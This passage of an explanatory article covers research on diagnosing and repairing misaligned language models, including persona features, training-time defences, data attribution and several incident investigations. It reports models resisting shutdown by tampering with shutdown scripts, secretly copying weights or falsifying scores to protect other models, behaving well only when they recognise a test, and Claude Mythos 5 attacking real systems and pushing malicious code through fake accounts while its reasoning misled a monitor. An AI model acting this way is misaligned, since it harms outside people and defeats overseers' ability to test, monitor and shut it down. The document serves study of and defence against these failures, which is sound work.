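Ten features remained, and subtracting them from misaligned models made the models less harmful. The strongest, which the researchers named "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make bad advice more likely. The model then also picks up those characters' other habits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the reverse change,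 in which features for a helpful assistant weaken.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. A single feature could make Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning on bad data never got above 35%. In Gemma 2, features chosen for their meaning produced 4.6% misaligned answers on average at their best setting, compared with 0.06% for a baseline of features drawn at random from those that had changed most. But only a fifth of the chosen features had any such effect, and the size of a feature's change did not predict which ones would.

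Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a figure that reflected one ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

This repair didn't need the explanation, because the training used no features and an engineer who had never heard of the toxic persona could have tried correct examples first. At most, the explanation makes it less surprising that so few examples were enough, if fine-tuning had mainly strengthened a character already present in the model.

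The feature was more useful as a warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data and found that the feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad. The usual test prompts showed no misalignment until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature therefore outperformed the baseline, an ordinary behavioural test, though the researchers already knew which feature to watch.

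### Faults that ordinary prompts miss

The repair with good data is also less complete than it looked. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On the usual questions, almost none of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the original bad data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

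That is still a low rate, but the gap was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in one dataset. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Models trained on 5% insecure code also misbehaved under the coding prompt. The toxic persona feature may therefore have detected a real fault at 5% that the standard questions did not reveal, although the two experiments diluted the insecure code with different kinds of good data.

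### Finding the features behind a bad answer

Model diffing requires a healthy version of the model for comparison, and the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a method that avoids both problems. They gave one misaligned model the same prompt several times and collected pairs of answers, one bad and one acceptable. For each answer, they scored every feature at each token of the prompt:

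δ = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*).

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the list of activations and *ā* is its average over many prompts. The gradient *g* measures how the loss on the answer changes with the activations, where a high loss means an unlikely answer. The score δ estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature's activity returned to its average, so a positive score means the feature made the answer more likely. The researchers subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the bad one, then averaged over tokens and pairs.

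Suppose a feature for outrage is 2 units above its average, and *g* · *d* is −0.3 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the acceptable one. The scores are 0.6 and −0.2, a difference of 0.8. A feature for medical questions might be 5 units above average, but if *g* · *d* is −0.1 for both answers, both scores are 0.5 and the difference is 0. The subtraction removes features that only reflect the subject of the prompt.

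Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model trained to give inaccurate health information, comparing the top 100 features by this attribution measure with the top 100 by change in activation. The attribution set included more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true of a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. One feature, for provocative and extreme language, ranked first for both faults.

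Attribution was better than its baseline at finding causes, but the researchers tested those causes by steering and did not retrain either model. An engineer would still have to use the features in training to make a lasting repair.

### Blocking features while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this without changing the training data. The engineer first identifies unwanted directions in the activations, then removes them throughout training. For a direction *v* of length 1, the activations *h* become

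*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

In the three-activation online shop example, the new reply (3, 1, 2) scored 1 along the direction for accepting false claims. Removing the direction gives (2.33, 0.67, 2.67), which scores 0. Training can't improve the model's predictions through a direction along which the score is always 0, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. After training, the engineer runs the model without removing the direction.

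Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that the method reduced misaligned behaviour in models that still learned the narrow task. It is harder to say whether it works better than adding good data, because neither of the two larger comparisons of defences described below includes this method.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise a change in the features instead of removing them. They chose 20 SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they minimised

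ordinary loss + λ · Σ max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²,

where *z* is a feature's strength in the model being trained and *z*₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty is zero unless a feature grows beyond its original strength. For features that weaken in misaligned models, it applies to decreases instead.

Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced 40% misaligned answers. A moderate λ lowered this to 21% with hardly any incoherent answers, and a very large one lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers after the blocked one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near normal. Penalising the same 20 features worked for six kinds of bad data, reducing misalignment by an average of 93% at one setting. Penalising random features, or those that had merely changed most, worked less well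 or not at all.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four other defences: a prompt that requests the bad behaviour during training, steering during training, steering after training, and a penalty on any change in the model's output probabilities. BLOCK-EM gave the best balance between preventing misalignment and learning the intended task. They did not compare it with adding good examples.

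With further passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. Copying the original model's activations into the blocked layer removed it again, so the misalignment still passed through that layer, probably through features outside the chosen 20. A new search found more features there, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The 20 features were an incomplete explanation, much like a circuit that omits its backup heads, except that here the backups formed during training.

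### Persona vectors and selected good data

Steering during training usually relies on persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. The vector for evil, for example, is the model's average activation when it answers a set of questions under an "evil" system prompt, minus its average activation when it answers the same questions under a helpful one.

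Preventive steering adds the evil vector to the activations during fine-tuning. If the vector already makes the model more evil, training no longer has to change the weights to do so. The weights should therefore shift less, and the engineer removes the vector after training. Inoculation prompting uses a prompt for the same purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" precedes every training example, and the developer leaves it out once the model is deployed. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes inoculation prompting as the leading defence against emergent misalignment.

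Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared both methods with adding good examples equal to 5% of the data. They selected these examples by

(*L*mis − *L*aligned) / (*L*aligned + ε),

where *L*mis is the average loss of several misaligned models on the example's answer, *L*aligned is the loss of an aligned model, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means that misaligned models find the good answer much less likely than the aligned model does. The method also discards refusals, and it doesn't use the models' activations.

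The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The "general" columns give the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which should be low. The "narrow" columns give the share of bad answers in the domain of the training data. In this experiment that share should be high, because a high share means the defence did not stop the model from learning what it was trained on.

| Defence | General, medical data | Narrow, medical data | General, legal data | Narrow, legal data |
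|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Penalty on changed output probabilities | 1.6% | 35.8% | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| Persona vector | 0.2% | 29.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Random good examples | 4.4% | 52.0% | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| Selected good examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 0.8% | 21.7% |

Across four datasets, the persona vector reduced general misalignment by 96.6% on average and selected good examples reduced it by 94.3%. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, so this difference means little. The persona vector produced more coherent answers, but it often stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

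The persona vector also failed in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A small Qwen model solved 66.3% of school maths problems before this training and 90.7% after it. With the persona vector at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38.3%, while adding good examples to the training gave an accuracy of at least 91.3%. Kaczér and colleagues therefore recommend adding selected good examples, a baseline that requires no interpretability.

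However, their tests used ordinary questions, and the defences based on good data and on prompts can both leave faults that such questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", which had no such effect on the original model. Even a prompt that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could trigger the behaviour that inoculation was meant to suppress. They did not test persona vectors or blocked features. Leaving fewer hidden faults would be a reason to prefer those methods, but this would have to be tested by comparing the defences on prompts that resemble the bad data.

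### Tracing a fault to its training examples

Another way to prevent the fault is to find and remove the examples responsible. Persona vectors can help with this too. For each training example, the engineer computes

*v* · (*a*training − *a*own),

where *v* is the persona vector, *a*training is the average activation on the answer in the data, and *a*own is the average on the answer the model would have given by itself. A high score suggests that the example will push the model towards the unwanted trait. A faster version skips the model's own answer and uses only *v* · *a*training.

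Influence functions instead estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training. For a measure of behaviour φ and an example *z*,

influence = −∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the example with respect to the weights, and ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour. The matrix *H* describes how the gradient of the total loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying ∇*L*(*z*) by the inverse of *H* estimates how far the example would move the weights.

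A model with a single weight θ shows how this can expose a wrong label. Suppose the model always predicts θ, and its training values are 4, 5, 6, 5 and 50, the last of which is a typing error for 5. With the loss ½(θ − *y*)² for each value *y*, the best θ is the average, 14. Let φ be the loss on a new case whose true value is 5. Its gradient is 14 − 5 = 9, and *H* is 1. The gradient for the wrong label is 14 − 50 = −36, so its influence is −9 × (−36) = 324. The influence of the value 4 is −9 × 10 = −90, and the other correct values also have negative scores. Only the typing error increases the loss on the new case. The method estimates that removing it would lower θ to 6.8, but retraining without it gives 5. In a language model, *H* is far too large to compute directly, so researchers use approximations.

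In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on something close to mislabelled data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems, half of which had deliberate mistakes in their solutions, and had a judge model rate how "evil" the resulting model was. They also introduced a combined method, which measures each example's influence on a persona vector instead of on a particular answer. They tested each method by removing the examples it ranked highest and retraining.

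The combined method did best on the maths problems and on three other datasets. The fast persona filter sometimes failed completely to find the faulty maths, probably because a wrong calculation doesn't look evil even if training on it has bad effects. It did better when the bad data resembled the test questions, and it took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,160 for influence functions. The main experiment compared the attribution methods only with each other, and not with simpler baselines such as checking each maths solution against the correct answer.

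Kowal and colleagues also filtered a real dataset of conversations that people had written to train assistants. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the fast filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8.

Paulo and colleagues included a stronger baseline, the classifier WildGuard, which judges harmfulness from the text alone. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each condition.

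| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Influence functions beat the classifier here, so their scores evidently reflect something about the examples beyond how harmful the text looks. But a five-point drop is a small repair, and someone who knows that all the advice is bad would do better to remove all of it. When half the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for influence functions. Filtering with WildGuard also worked in that case, although Paulo and colleagues still judged influence scores the better filter. The most influential examples differed between models, so an engineer would have to repeat the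 calculation for each model.

A feature that responds strongly to a text can also mislead someone choosing which training data to remove. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The subject of the text was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and a filter based on these features could delete a lot of harmless fiction.

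### Features as a training signal

An engineer can also use a model's activations to reward good answers. At Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking such claims normally requires a strong model with web search, which is expensive to run for every answer in reinforcement learning. They instead trained probes to predict the result of the check from the activations.

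1. Gemma 3 12B answers long factual questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the claims in the answers and checks them on the web.
2. Probes on Gemma's activations learn to locate the claims and predict which ones Gemini would reject.
3. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether a withdrawal or correction solved the problem.
4. These estimates become the main part of the reward, and reinforcement learning makes successful responses more likely.

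The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. In this version, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim and the probes helped choose the best. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from placing the corrections in the answer while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. A developer who keeps the new weights but stops running the probes therefore loses most of the benefit.

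One baseline was the original Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning. It achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so the complete system did much better, though not all of the gain came from training. Another baseline had Gemma grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. When each method chose among 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, against an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. These costs don't show which reward would train the better model.

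Gemini also graded the final results, using much the same procedure as for the training labels, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both the labels and the grades. The researchers audited the labels by hand to guard against this. They also checked for side effects. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, down from 63.6), so it had not just become more evasive. Its scores on ten standard tests stayed close to the original's, with the largest drop, from 69.2 to 67.2, on a test of general knowledge.

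A model trained on a signal from its own activations may learn to satisfy the signal without fixing the fault, which would make the signal less reliable for monitoring. Prasad and colleagues write that their reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the model being trained can affect its reward only through the text it writes, not by changing its own activations. The reward also requires that text to be readable and on topic. After training, the probes chose corrections about as well from the new model's activations as from the frozen copy's. The researchers accept that this could change with more training.

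## Explaining failures of released models

Researchers chose most of the faults described so far and could reproduce them at will. A developer whose released model fails may have to work out the cause from only one puzzling score or one long transcript. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published several such investigations since 2025. They looked inside the model in some cases and found an answer without doing so in others.

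### A perfect score on a test the model recognised

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, also tested the model and found little deception, but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason (Fortune, 2025).

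A simple formula shows how this can hide a fault. If a model recognises a share *r* of the tests, then

measured rate = *r* · *a* + (1 − *r*) · *b*,

where *a* is how often it misbehaves when it recognises a test and *b* is how often it misbehaves otherwise. Suppose *a* is 0%, *b* is 8% and the model recognises 95% of the tests. The measured rate is then 0.4%, and a developer who runs 100 tests has about a two in three chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all. Training that only raises *r* will make the score look better and leave *b* as it was.

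Anthropic's interpretability team computed a steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated and subtracted it during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model, covers the effects in scenarios designed to tempt the model and in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

The steering at least partly repaired the test, but it did not repair the model, whose weights stayed the same. The 8% estimate of *b* could be too low if the model still recognised some tests, or too high if the steering damaged the model's judgement in other ways. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so the result doesn't suggest that Sonnet 4.5 was secretly less aligned than they were.

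Features helped support the diagnosis. According to Transformer, features for a scenario being artificial became active when Sonnet 4.5 read a series of emails meant to trick it into blackmail. Suppressing them made the model mention tests much less often and sometimes increased misaligned behaviour. But a simple steering vector recovered the hidden 8%. SAE features would be worth the effort of training a dictionary only if they uncovered more misbehaviour than such a vector without doing more damage. In AxBench, they steered slightly worse than a difference of averages.

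Other models soon showed the same problem. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic as explaining that it withheld full results on blackmail and similar scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised tests without saying so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, appeared even more aware of being evaluated than Claude Opus 4.6.

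### Gemini and the order to shut down

Google DeepMind's interpretability team could explain a different failure by reading what the model wrote. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model had to solve a series of maths problems and requested each one by running a command. After the third request, a message announced that the next request would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed, it could never submit its answers. The researchers counted it as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately.

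| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 attempts. In the second condition, the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it unusable. Whenever it failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. This suggested that the prompt didn't make clear to the model which instruction mattered more, so the researchers added that to the prompt. They also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown.

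The new prompt also stopped the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. This repair only required changing the prompt, and it tested the diagnosis, because self-preservation should have been strongest when the model was told about its replacement. But 1,000 attempts without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers say that resistance could return in a modified environment, and that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible.

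Models don't always follow clear instructions. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of tests despite instructions to allow it even if the task was unfinished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports, from more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, that they obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

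One reader of Google DeepMind's study objected to the word "ambiguity". The reader argued that a model may work out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, and obey only because explicit instructions currently outweigh that goal. Developers would then have to write an instruction against every harmful shortcut, which they can't do. One of the researchers replied that a model trying to finish its task is enough to explain the results, and that they are no evidence for a general drive to survive. Both think the model resisted because it was trying to complete its task, but they disagree about whether the same reasoning will become more dangerous as models plan further ahead.

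Unclear priorities are a less natural explanation for a later finding. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models sometimes falsified another model's scores or secretly copied its weights to save it from shutdown. Dawn Song, who led the research, said the prompt never mentioned protecting the other model.

### What Claude Mythos 5 treated as real

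Anthropic had a harder case to explain in 2026, because the model's written reasoning was part of the problem. Several Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 outside machines, then used a leaked password to enter a company's database.

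Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* criticised that account for overlooking motivated reasoning, in which arguments are found to support a conclusion already reached. Anthropic withdrew the claim in its fuller assessment of 9 September, writing that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements.

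The investigators first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. These copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, while the model in the original transcript had clearly identified only 1% as real. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently in the middle of the task.

They then paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. This fell to around 15% within 200 further actions, and was near zero when the package went online. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when they promised in the question to keep its answer private (27%, against 13% otherwise).

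The most informative experiments involved editing the transcript and running the model again. Adding stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when the transcript stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

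Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, 90% of runs stopped, compared with only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. The model seems to have continued partly because it had already started.

A similar attack by Claude Opus 4.7 had a different cause. The model wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business hardly changed how often the model approached the target (69% before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore needed a different remedy from the other model, which had mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

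### Turning activations into text

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5's activations were inconsistent with its words. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "probably" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

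The other tool was the natural language autoencoder mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as a response to the difficulty of interpreting the output of SAEs and attribution graphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the part that describes an activation *h* together with the part that rebuilds it as *ĥ*. The training favours descriptions that keep

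‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

small. A description can therefore earn a reward for containing useful clues even if some of what it states is false. If the word "real" often accompanies working payment pages, for example, including it might improve the reconstruction whether or not the model under study has considered the question.

Mythos 5 once wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder described the page as real. A similar signal appeared in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) for which the model explicitly reasoned that the environment was simulated. This is only suggestive, because the page was in fact real, and copies of the model shown such evidence in isolation usually recognised it as real. The description may reflect information in the activations that didn't affect the model's decision.

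The investigators also searched for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to their questions. They generated five descriptions per answer and counted a signal only if it appeared in at least three. This happened in 103 of 2,430 answers, or about 4%. If each description contained a false signal with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing this filter would be

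10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

At *p* = 0.18 this is also about 4%, so an 18% error rate in single descriptions could produce the entire result. Errors may not be independent, and a mistake that recurs whenever the tool reads the same activation would pass the filter more often. Anthropic also notes that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so "building a justification" may describe only the text it was writing.

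A comparison group helped somewhat with the internal research model involved in another of the attacks. When asked whether it would proceed if its target were certainly real, the model usually answered no but carried on anyway. The autoencoder showed stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But the model did not carry on after only 15 answers, and at the same rate fewer than one of those would be expected to show such signs.

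Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive by itself, and trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The autoencoder did better in the audit of a deliberately misaligned model mentioned earlier, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents using it could succeed even without access to the model's training data. That audit tested whether the descriptions lead an investigator to the right answer. An investigator who already knows what happened and searches thousands of descriptions for one suspicious theme needs to know how often a single description is true, which the audit did not measure.

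### What outside investigators found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, investigated a separate incident in its own cybersecurity tests. It had deliberately allowed internet access during the tests. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

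In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary the model used to keep track of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the seven models tested, six frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

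Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

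This comes from a different incident and agrees with Anthropic's main finding. It also exposes a weakness in one of the methods Anthropic trusts most, because what a model says when asked about an attack can be a poor guide to whether it will attack. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and staff for a further investigation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible reasons are improved training (a lower *b* in the earlier formula) and evaluation awareness (a higher *r*). Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because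 it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

### Changes to monitoring and training

The diagnosis of biased reasoning pointed to a weakness in one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic has since added a monitor for this kind of incident.

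Anthropic also searched its training process for the origin of the bias and found no single cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by correctly pointing out that a website was simulated. Anthropic has since corrected or dropped many of these tasks, mostly because its routine monitoring had flagged them.

A comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 gives the best evidence about training. The company had prepared tasks that teach a model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and employees preferred the version without them. It later compared the final model with a version trained on more of these tasks, using a grader that scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

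| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 5.2 |
| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Version with more tasks about limits | 2.8 |

Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake and has expanded this kind of training. The final model's rewards had also changed to discourage unnecessary questions to the user, so the extra tasks may not have caused the whole difference.

Training did therefore change, but the case for the change rests on the models' behavior. The template lens and the autoencoder did not identify which tasks to add. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had also improved before Anthropic began to track biased reasoning closely. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, they took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Ordinary changes to training can thus reduce the fault considerably without an explanation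 of what happens inside the model. However, in every harmful run the model had described its surroundings as fake, and it was right.

### When there is less reasoning to read

Google DeepMind solved the Gemini case by reading the model's reasoning, and Anthropic also relied heavily on written reasoning, even where it was misleading. This will be harder with models that solve more problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey gave that as one reason for Anthropic's change of priorities. Removing Mythos 5's biased arguments helped the monitor, but when a model acts without writing down its reasons, researchers have nothing to remove and no hint about which experiment to try.

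Investigators can still edit a transcript and run the model again. This works well for testing whether a company's name or an unclear instruction affected the model's behavior. It works less well for evaluation awareness, because a more realistic scenario may still contain a clue that only the model detects. Activations could then provide evidence that the text and edits to it cannot, as they did for Sonnet 4.5. The interpretability tools would have to be more reliable than they were on Mythos 5, since investigators would have less written reasoning to check them against.

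### How to tell whether the explanation fixed the fault

A developer who finds a cause, retrains a model and sees the fault disappear has not shown that the explanation helped, because the same retraining might have worked without it. To find out, the developer could train several versions from the same starting point, with equal amounts of data and computing time. The results below are invented.

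| Training after the incident | Fault on new tasks |
|---|---|
| More of the usual training | 40% |
| Retraining by a team that knows only what went wrong | 12% |
| Retraining guided by experiments on behaviour | 6% |
| Retraining guided by those experiments and an explanation of the internals | 5% |

For Mythos 5, the team in the third row might use the finding about reminders and train on tasks that state their limits hundreds of actions before the temptation to break them. The team in the fourth row might also penalise a feature that appears to drive the rationalisation. Comparing the first row with the last would attribute a gain of 35 percentage points to the explanation, but it added only one point to the gain from experiments on behaviour. With 500 test runs per version, the margin of error on that one-point difference is almost three points either way, so the difference could be due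 to chance.

Each team would have to train its version several times, because results vary between training runs. Another version should penalise a randomly chosen feature, to check whether penalising any feature would help. The developer should write down beforehand which behaviour the explanation predicts will change. Afterwards, the developer should restore the feature to its old strength to see whether the fault returns. All the versions need testing with evaluation awareness suppressed, since otherwise the winning method may be the one that best taught the model to recognise a test.
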